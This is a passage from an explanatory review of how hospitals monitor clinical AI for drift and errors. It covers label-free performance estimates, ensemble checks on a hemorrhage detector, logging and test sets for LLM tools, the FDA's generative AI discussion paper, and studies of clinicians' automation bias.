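On the altered images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 58 of the 60 combinations and the output monitor in 31. On unaltered images, each raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representation lay in directions that had no effect on the five scores.

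A representation monitor can also miss changes that affect the output. When Badea and colleagues repeated the study with two other architectures, they changed the representation just enough to add a constant to every output score. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, which also made the predictions worse, but the representation monitor detected none. In the original two classifiers, the representation monitor had detected five of six such shifts.

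### Which signals predicted harm

The researchers then asked whether any signal available without labels could predict how much harm a condition would do. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the medical condition, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% for a patient who has the medical condition contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the average.

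For each signal, they fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of alteration in one model and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model. The table divides the error of these predictions by the error of always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 are better than the guess. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
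|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in average output scores | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

For the Brier score, the first three signals were significantly better than the guess, and the representation signals were not. The ranking nearly reversed for the AUROC and F1, although the study did not test those differences for significance. The shift in average probabilities measures how far the predictions have moved, which is close to what the Brier score measures. Badea and colleagues caution that the two are calculated partly from the same quantities. The AUROC does not change if every probability rises by the same amount. MMD on the probabilities was never the best signal, but it was the only one of the three output signals that beat the guess on all three measures.

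These rankings are provisional because both classifiers fell short of the protocol's minimum average AUROC of 0.75 on the NIH images, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol didn't cover the case where both failed, so the researchers kept them and narrowed their claims. The two later architectures, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772, confirmed the split between representation (six alarms out of six) and output (none). That result rests on algebra and hardly depends on classifier quality, but the predictions of harm may well depend on it.

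The conditions were also artificial. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared the loss of accuracy in chest X-ray stress tests with the loss under real changes of scanner and patient group. The correlation was 0.93 when a generative model had altered the images to look as if they came from another scanner or patient group, but only 0.30 for the best of the conventional image edits. The accuracy a classifier loses when blur is added may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will lose on a new scanner.

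### Averaging the model's confidence

A more direct approach is to estimate accuracy itself without labels. This is possible with a calibrated model because its predicted risks can be used to calculate how often its predictions should be correct. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) use these risks to estimate the usual performance measures.

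Suppose a model flags patients with a risk of 50% or more. Of ten patients, it flags four, with risks of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Of the other six, one has a risk of 40%, one has a risk of 20%, and the remaining four have risks of 10% each.

expected true alerts: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3

expected missed cases: 0.4 + 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1

That leaves one false alert and five patients who correctly received no alert. Without using any observed outcomes, we get an estimated positive predictive value of 3/4 = 75%, a sensitivity of about 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, and an accuracy of 8/10 = 80%.

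The method assumes that the model is calibrated for the current patients. Concept drift breaks this assumption without changing the unlabeled data. If a new treatment halves the risk of all ten patients but their records look the same, an average of only 1.5 of the four alerts will be correct. The actual positive predictive value is then 37.5% and the actual accuracy 70%, but the estimates remain at 75% and 80%. Kivimäki and colleagues explain that no method can recover the actual figures in this situation from unlabeled data, even an unlimited amount.

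Prevalence shift also breaks the assumption. In the earlier worked example, the estimated positive predictive value would have stayed at 47% when the true value fell to 14%.

In tests on real data, the method's estimates were less accurate when the model was poorly calibrated. For a model that predicted hypertension, the accuracy estimate was off by 0.4 percentage points on patients like those in its training data, where the calibration error was 1.2 points. On a different population, the calibration error rose to 14.8 points. The accuracy estimate was then off by 6.2 points (the true accuracy was 60.4%), and the estimate of positive predictive value was off by 11.4 points. For a hospital readmission model whose calibration hardly changed, the accuracy estimate was off by only 1.9 points. Across all eight datasets in the study, the correlation between calibration error and the error in estimated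 accuracy was 0.96.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested this method on chest X-rays along with two others that correct for poor calibration at the start. One takes the accuracy measured on labeled data and subtracts any later drop in average confidence. The other sets a confidence threshold using the labeled data, so that if the model is 90% accurate, 90% of labeled cases exceed the threshold. The share of new cases that exceed it is then the estimated accuracy. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the X-rays came from the same source as the training data, and by about 5 points when they came from other sources.

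They also built a shortcut into the images by adding white bars to the sides of X-rays, mostly those showing fluid around the lungs, and trained a model on them. When they tested the model on images where the bars were more often misleading, its accuracy fell. The estimates also fell, but by less than the actual accuracy. When they varied the prevalence between 5% and 95%, every method made serious errors on some measures. The researchers therefore recommend combining these estimates with tests that detect and identify shifts.

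*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* introduces PAPE, a method that partly corrects performance estimates for covariate shift. It trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones and uses it to give more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. It then recalibrates the model on the weighted data, for which outcomes are known, and averages the model's confidence to estimate performance. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, reports that PAPE gave the best estimates in more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from the US census, but is not guaranteed to work under concept drift. PAPE also needs old patients who resemble the new ones. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, points out that confidence scores reflect doubt between overlapping diagnoses much better than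 they reflect unfamiliarity with a kind of image. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about images unlike any it was trained on.

### Predicting the errors with a second model

A hospital can train a second model on past cases to predict where the first one goes wrong, instead of relying on the first model's own confidence. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If a classifier does badly on portable X-rays, for example, the second model only has to recognize a portable X-ray.

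Amoukou and colleagues developed this idea in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They found that error models are usually bad at predicting the size of an error but better at separating large errors from small ones. Their method therefore uses labeled data to set a cut-off, chosen so that the original model's error was small in at most 20% of the cases above it. In use, the method tracks the share of cases above the cut-off.

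The method assumes that false suspicions do not become more common after deployment. For example, the error model may have learned that portable X-rays are difficult to classify. If the hospital then buys better portable machines and uses them more, suspicions will rise and cause a false alarm, even though the classifier now performs well on these images. Under concept drift, the hospital may get no alarm when errors increase, because the error model learned from the old relation between inputs and outcomes and has no basis for flagging the new errors.

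In one test, the researchers trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the shifts that increased the error, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 1% of these shifts. Many of the shifts that the method missed may have been trivial, since the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful.

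Badea and colleagues included a simplified version in their X-ray study, where it predicted the Brier score no better than the average guess. They don't consider this a fair test because their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors. The result still shows that a hospital should check how well an error model works before relying on the alarms.

### Five models that check a hemorrhage detector

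Disagreement among several models is another possible sign of error, and measuring it requires no access to a commercial product's internals. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used this method to monitor an FDA-cleared AI that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five neural networks of different designs for the same task, using 18,370 public scans. For each new scan, they counted how many of the five agreed with the AI. They tested this on 2,919 scans from Stanford, their own institution. Of these scans, 1,315 showed a hemorrhage.

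| | AI correct | AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement is informative, since the AI was four times as likely to be wrong when at least one network disagreed with it. But all five networks agreed with the AI in 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Of those 138 errors, 117 were missed hemorrhages. The AI missed 532 of the 1,315 hemorrhages in total. The unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding, such as calcification. Fang and colleagues worry that unanimous agreement in such cases could give radiologists false confidence.

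The method assumes that the networks make different mistakes from the AI. Using different designs only partly ensures this, because a faint hemorrhage is hard for all of them to detect. The networks may also have learned from the same images as the AI, whose manufacturer does not disclose its training data.

Fang and colleagues then worked out when a warning is worthwhile. If the AI reported a hemorrhage, they warned the radiologist when no more than two of the five networks agreed with it. If it reported none, they warned only when all five disagreed with it. They assumed that a warned radiologist would always correct the AI's error. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, which are warnings about scans that the AI had read correctly.

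| Share of scans with hemorrhage | AI positive: gain | AI positive: false alarms | AI negative: gain | AI negative: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

They conclude that warnings about negative results are worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30%. But they treat an unnecessary second look as being as bad as a missed hemorrhage, which few radiologists would accept. At a prevalence of 5%, the warnings would catch about four missed hemorrhages and raise about 14 false alarms for every 1,000 negative results. Whether that is too many false alarms depends on how busy the radiologists are and how much they trust the warnings.

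Fang and colleagues also propose that a hospital could track agreement from month to month as a sign of drift, but they did not test this. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, their later policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the networks performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups. A drop in agreement may therefore mean that the patients have become harder for the five networks, while the AI works as well as before. The networks also need labeled training data for each new task.

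Agreement among several models does not rule out concept drift if they were all trained on data from the same period. Guan and colleagues give the example of an updated guideline that changes the diagnosis for patients with the same features. Models trained under the old guideline would still agree with one another and be confident in the wrong diagnosis. Average confidence and predicted errors have the same problem because they are calculated from the inputs alone.

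### Sequential tests and a small labeled sample

A hospital that checks any of these estimates every week will eventually get a false alarm, as it would with a CUSUM chart. A sequential test published by Podkopaev and Ramdas in 2022 limits the probability of ever raising one, however long the monitoring lasts. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the average error since monitoring began, with a margin wide enough to hold at all times at once. It raises an alarm when

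lower bound on average error so far > upper bound on reference error + tolerance

The original test uses true labels and assumes nothing about the kind of shift, so it can detect concept drift. Amoukou and colleagues apply it to suspected errors instead, so the limit on false alarms holds only if false suspicions have not become more common.

The guarantee makes the test slow to detect late changes, because the average includes every patient since the start. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 20% after that, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average passes 15% only after another 1,000 patients, and the safety margin delays the alarm further. A hospital can restart the test at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

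Labels for every patient are rarely available, but a few may be enough. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labeled sample with a large number of provisional labels from another model, such as a large language model:

estimated error = error against provisional labels, all cases + (error against true labels − error against provisional labels, labeled sample)

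Suppose a classifier disagrees with the provisional labels on 8% of 2,000 X-rays. Radiologists label another 200, chosen at random. On these, the classifier's error is 12% against the radiologists' labels and 7% against the provisional labels, so the provisional labels understate the error by 5 points. Adding this to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

This estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the provisional labels are, although bad ones make it less precise. The limit on false alarms also holds without any assumption about the labeling model. Under concept drift, the true labels reveal the change and the correction grows. The method does require a representative labeled sample, which biopsy results alone do not provide.

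### When to watch, when to label and when to stop

When the inputs or the representation change but the outputs stay stable, the model is worth watching. Staff should look for a new scanner, a software update or a new source of referrals, and check whether the change persists or is concentrated in one group. Badea and colleagues advise against taking a model out of use on this evidence alone, because such a change can be harmless, as it was in six of their interventions.

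The hospital should label a sample of cases when the outputs shift, when estimated accuracy falls, or when other models disagree more often with the AI. None of these signals proves harm. In the X-ray study, calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations, and the hemorrhage detector was correct on about 65% of the scans on which at least one network disagreed with it. A new treatment, guideline or laboratory test that affects the predicted condition also justifies labeling, because concept drift may not trigger any of the monitors. For the same reason, the hospital needs to label some randomly chosen cases all the time.

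If 3% of patients have the condition, a hospital would need a simple random sample of about 2,300 patients to get the 70 or so cases needed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. It can use a smaller sample by sampling high-risk patients more heavily and then correcting for the known sampling rates, but it must still include some low-risk patients, or it won't find the missed cases that the model scored as very low risk.

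A hospital needs evidence of harm before it stops using a model, normally a labeled sample in which performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. It has reason to act sooner if the model obviously malfunctions, as when the kidney model classed every kidney as obstructed, or if the warning signs are strong, the consequences for patients are serious and labels will take months to arrive. In the second case, whoever has the authority can suspend the model while staff collect the labels. The hospital should set the tolerance before monitoring starts, because people may be tempted to loosen it once a model they rely on has exceeded it.

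## Monitoring clinical tools built on large language models

Large language models (LLMs) generate text in response to written instructions, called prompts. Clinicians use them to summarize records, draft letters and get advice on diagnosis or treatment. Most of the methods described so far need numbers to compare, but these tools take in and produce free text. An encoder can turn text into numbers, as it does for images, though a shift in those numbers may only mean that a new doctor writes longer notes. There is often no label either, because two good summaries of the same hospital stay can differ in almost every sentence, and nobody can score them against a single correct answer.

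The same question can also get different answers because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so one changed answer is not evidence of drift. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe a tool at UC San Diego Health that extracts answers from patient records for a report on the quality of sepsis care. It puts each question to the model several times and takes a majority vote. On average, two answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 100% for pregnancy status but 86.4% for identifying infections, which required the model to interpret notes. The model gave at least one conflicting answer for 36.6% of patients when asked whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital.

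A sepsis model loses accuracy as patients become less like those in its training data. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals cannot assume the same of LLMs, which were not trained for one task in one population. They still expect an LLM to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. The supplier can also change the model even when nothing at the hospital changes. Suppliers of hosted models do this without announcing a new version, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026).

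### What can change and how it shows

| Change | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Model version | Answers to fixed questions change, or other software can no longer read the output |
| Prompt | Answers change from the day of the edit, but only in tasks that use that prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Citations point to different sources, or older facts disappear from answers |
| Note templates | Errors cluster in one department or type of note |
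| What staff use the tool for | New kinds of request appear in the log, while results on old test cases stay the same |

Duke University Health System has seen changes of the third and fifth kinds. Its tool, Scout, answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026 Duke replaced the option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year limit. A question about an operation five years ago could then get a different answer from the same model and prompt. In July, Duke also opened Scout to thousands more clinicians, and weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 in two weeks. Half of the senior physicians' requests were for summaries, while registered nurses most often asked Scout to evaluate something. Test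 cases based on physicians' requests would therefore represent nurses' requests poorly.

LLMs can misread local shorthand. In a Kenyan deployment, a model expanded "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". A new template that introduced such abbreviations could cause a sudden cluster of errors.

Hospitals have several ways to look for these changes, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds only weak evidence that many monitoring methods work, particularly for generative AI.

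### Logging every call

Without a record of which model produced which answer, a hospital can't trace an error or find the other patients it affected. Noori and colleagues propose a standard called MedLog, which creates a record each time a person or program calls a model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, intermediate steps, the outputs, later outcomes, and user feedback. For an LLM, the inputs include the prompt, and the intermediate steps can include documents the model retrieved.

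The clearest evidence that such logs help comes from a conventional model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. The model apparently treated the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors were not worried. Its developers had checked for this before deployment and found only a minor effect, because their analysis excluded time points with missing measurements. The pattern was visible across the 223,840 logged predictions, though nobody at the bedside could have seen it.

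The version field depends on the supplier's labels, so if the supplier alters a model without changing its name, the log will show the same version before and after. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) tested ChatGPT through its public interface, where the page showed the product name but no stable identifier for the underlying build.

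### Rerunning a fixed test set

A hospital can detect unannounced changes to a model by asking it the same questions again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. The software reruns the set whenever the model, prompt, retrieval method or document collection changes. Answers may be worded differently, but new factual errors or weaker refusals count as failures. Because suppliers don't always announce updates, the hospital also needs to run the set on a schedule.

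Average scores can miss failures introduced by a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise average accuracy while the model starts to fail on cases it used to get right, and that no single signal, such as the model's confidence, predicts which ones. Suppose a model passes 180 of 200 cases before an update and 184 after it. The new version may have fixed 12 cases and broken 8, and those 8 could all involve drug doses. Chishti likewise found, in exploratory tests of several model versions, that tests aimed at particular risks revealed declines that overall scores missed.

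Random variation complicates the comparison of test results before and after an update. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each case on any run, the results of two runs will differ, on average, for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. In a set of 200, that is 36 changed results without any update. If the hospital runs every case five times in each test and takes the majority result, the expected number falls to about three.

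There is little direct evidence that fixed tests catch silent updates in hospitals. In a study of LLMs that grade essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), regular test prompts revealed within hours that the supplier had restricted access to an older model. Such a restriction is easier to notice than a subtle change in behavior. In a small study, Harada asked ChatGPT which of two things was harder, using a list that included marshmallow, steel, justice and death. ChatGPT's answer stayed the same for all 64 pairs that Harada repeated. Changing the language or tone of the prompt reversed none of 36 comparisons, while a broader change to the prompt reversed three. Harada ran the test in one session, so the study does not show whether it would detect an update. The comparisons also have no obvious bearing on the safety of medical advice.

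The answers to a test set can also go out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of LLMs on Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline. It had already changed the scoring of other questions twice, and it warns that scores from before and after such changes are not comparable. A hospital that updates its test answers has to rescore the old model's stored replies before it can compare that model with the new one.

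### Expert review of sampled outputs

Test cases cover only the problems that someone anticipated, so hospitals also need clinicians to read real outputs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review at 16 Kenyan clinics, where a tool using GPT-4o commented on clinicians' notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 outputs (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those 115, 67 made it into the final notes at least in part. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

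The same reviewers judged that 99% of the outputs followed local guidelines, so a hospital that checked only for this would have concluded that the tool was almost flawless.

Reviews of this size are expensive to repeat. If a hospital reads 100 outputs a month and 3.4% contain fabrications, it will find 3.4 such outputs a month on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the rate doubled, the count in most months would still be within two standard deviations of the old average. Sampled review is therefore a good way to learn what kinds of error occur, but a slow way to detect that they have become more common.

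### A second model as grader

A second LLM can check far more outputs than clinicians can, for example by comparing each statement in a summary with the record. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLMs used as graders. Where researchers compared the grader with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. It was strong, for example, in one study of summaries of several documents. The studies used different measures, including percent agreement, kappa and correlation, so an overall percentage would mean little.

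Percent agreement can be especially misleading when errors are rare. A grader that approved every output in the Kenyan clinics would have agreed with the physicians about fabrications 96.6% of the time without finding any. Before relying on a grader, a hospital should therefore check what share of the errors clinicians identified the grader also catches, and how many good outputs it flags.

Graders also have biases. According to Li and colleagues, they may prefer longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two answers, or text from related models. They can also make the same mistakes as the model they check. OpenAI's models served as graders in 90 of the 134 studies, so a hospital whose tool runs on an OpenAI model would be better off choosing a grader from another company.

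An LLM used to grade a clinical tool's output can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* examined five updates to grader models. Their strictness shifted every time, and their agreement with human raters clearly rose in two cases and fell in two. These models graded essays, not medical text, but the problem is the same. A hospital that updates the tool and the grader together cannot tell which caused a change in the scores.

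Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a grader screen all outputs and that people review the ones it flags. This would miss errors in the outputs the grader approves, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of those. The hospital can then use that sample to correct the grader's error rate, as described earlier for provisional labels.

### Edits and complaints

Edits and complaints are easy to collect, but they record only what users notice and choose to act on. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. Feedback is also patchy. In a MedLog pilot that monitored tetanus patients in Vietnam, about a third of the records (1,105 of 3,406) included clinicians' notes on the patient or the model.

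A low edit rate is hard to interpret. In the Kenyan study, clinicians did not change their notes in response to the tool in 62% of consultations. They might have found nothing useful in the advice, or they might not have read it. When a tool drafts the note itself, clinicians may leave the draft unchanged because it is correct or because they did not check it. A sudden change in the edit rate after an update is more informative than the rate itself.

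Pooling reports from several tools can make a weak signal visible. Kellogg and colleagues imagine three tools that all summarize text, each with a few complaints about missing information. Suppose each tool's monthly complaints rise from the usual four to seven. For one tool, that is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Across all three, complaints rise from 12 to 21, which is 2.6 standard deviations above normal and would justify searching for a common cause, such as records too long for the model to handle.

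### What Duke found

Scout combines most of these methods. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks, and Duke logged them all. Yeh and colleagues describe two defects.

In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians document doses could spot the error. The developers told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, and later extended this rule to every user. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

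The other defect turned up in testing in May. If the component that searches the record failed partway through a task, Scout could in principle write an answer without evidence. The developers moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

Both defects came from the tool's design, not from drift, and people found them through testing and expert review. The study did not measure accuracy again after the wider launch, so it can't show how many errors went unnoticed. Employees of the institute that built Scout wrote the study. In an earlier trial, a manual check of 187 claims found no fabrications, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

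Duke sets stricter requirements as more people use a saved prompt. A trial with up to about five users requires a success rate above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patient cases. With five cases, all must succeed, but a prompt that is accurate only 70% of the time would still pass the accuracy test 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The next stage requires at least 30 test runs, and full approval adds automated fact-checking and audits by a grader model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Only two of the 752 saved prompts had received full approval by August, and saved prompts accounted for 19% of tasks. For the other tasks, safety depended on Scout's general safeguards and on the user checking the answer.

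### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency took comments until October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years.

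The paper outlines three possible parts of a monitoring program after release, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026):

- repeating the device's benchmark tests at intervals, with pass marks set in advance
- having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

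The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, notes in her commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

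The FDA asks several questions about changes to a model that the device's manufacturer does not control, including how manufacturers should detect them. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The FDA also asks how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's discussion paper would require an LLM that judges test results to be as independent as a human expert, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics sells services to device makers and has long lobbied for the use of such LLMs, but it quotes the passage directly.

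Even if these ideas become policy, they may not apply to many of the tools hospitals now use. Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

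## Whether clinicians notice when the AI is wrong

Duke relies partly on users to check Scout's answers, and hospitals expect the same of clinicians who use other AI tools. Clinicians may be good at rejecting wrong outputs for individual patients but still fail to notice that the system has become less reliable over weeks or months.

### Wrong suggestions about one patient

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

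| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of these mammograms they would have misjudged without any suggestion.

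*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this baseline in a study of a diagnostic assistant. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the physicians its suggestions.

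The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where it was displayed, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of them (57%). The suggestion was wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and the physician independently made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%). At that rate, physicians would have matched about 21 of the 51 displayed errors without seeing them, so the display may have caused only about eight of the matches.

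The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). After adjustment for physician and case, it was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the display may have had no effect or a large one. The study would have needed roughly 140 wrong suggestions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

Many studies report only the first of these percentages. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The rate in the Spanish study would be 57% by that definition, although most of the matches might have occurred without the display.

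Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the display and 62% without it, after adjustment. But on the easiest quarter of the cases, they did about 8 points worse with the assistant. That result is uncertain because the researchers defined a case as easy if physicians had done well on it without help, so cases that went well by luck also counted as easy. The company that makes the assistant is among the affiliations listed on the paper.

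*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from Pakistan, provides firmer evidence that wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the other group, and the difference after adjustment was 18 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, they differed by about 37 points on the other three.

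*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the AI recommendations, although doing so was optional. The comparison group received good advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

### Errors that clinicians caught

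In a British mammography experiment, readers handled the AI's false alarms much better than the cancers it missed. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from the national screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined the mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases. For cancers the AI had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. For healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

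An experienced reader can look at a false mark and decide that the spot is harmless. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check and has to search the whole image as thoroughly as they would without the AI. Eye tracking suggested that readers searched slightly less thoroughly in these cases, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without the AI.

The scores next to the marks may also have helped readers dismiss false alarms. One normal mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

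Pathologists showed a similar pattern in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight pathologists each examined 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without an AI. The AI mistook three precancerous lesions for invasive cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three, although the AI had reported high confidence in two of those wrong diagnoses.

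The pathologists did less well when the AI missed a cancer. In 312 readings of slides with cancer, they had the AI's help and still missed the cancer 35 times. The AI had missed it too in 19 of those 35 readings. Only five of the 19 errors were clearly due to the AI, because in those cases the pathologist had found the cancer without it. The platform had labeled the AI's confidence as low on every slide involved, but the less experienced pathologists followed the prediction anyway. Even so, the AI helped overall, because without it the pathologists missed the cancer about 54 times in the same number of readings.

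This study also shows why a hospital should not assume that a clinician who disagrees with the AI has caught an error. The pathologists disagreed with the AI on 32% of slides, but they corrected an AI mistake in only about 30% of those cases. In the rest, their own diagnosis was wrong.

Experience can make clinicians better at dismissing false findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI had marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the AI. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These percentages are imprecise, since each comes from only 30 readings.

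Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did, but deferred to the AI more often if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

The radiologists and pathologists could compare the AI's output with an image they knew how to read. Clinicians who use a risk score or a prediction of how a patient will respond to treatment often have no such evidence, and can discover that the AI is wrong only from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from these outcomes.

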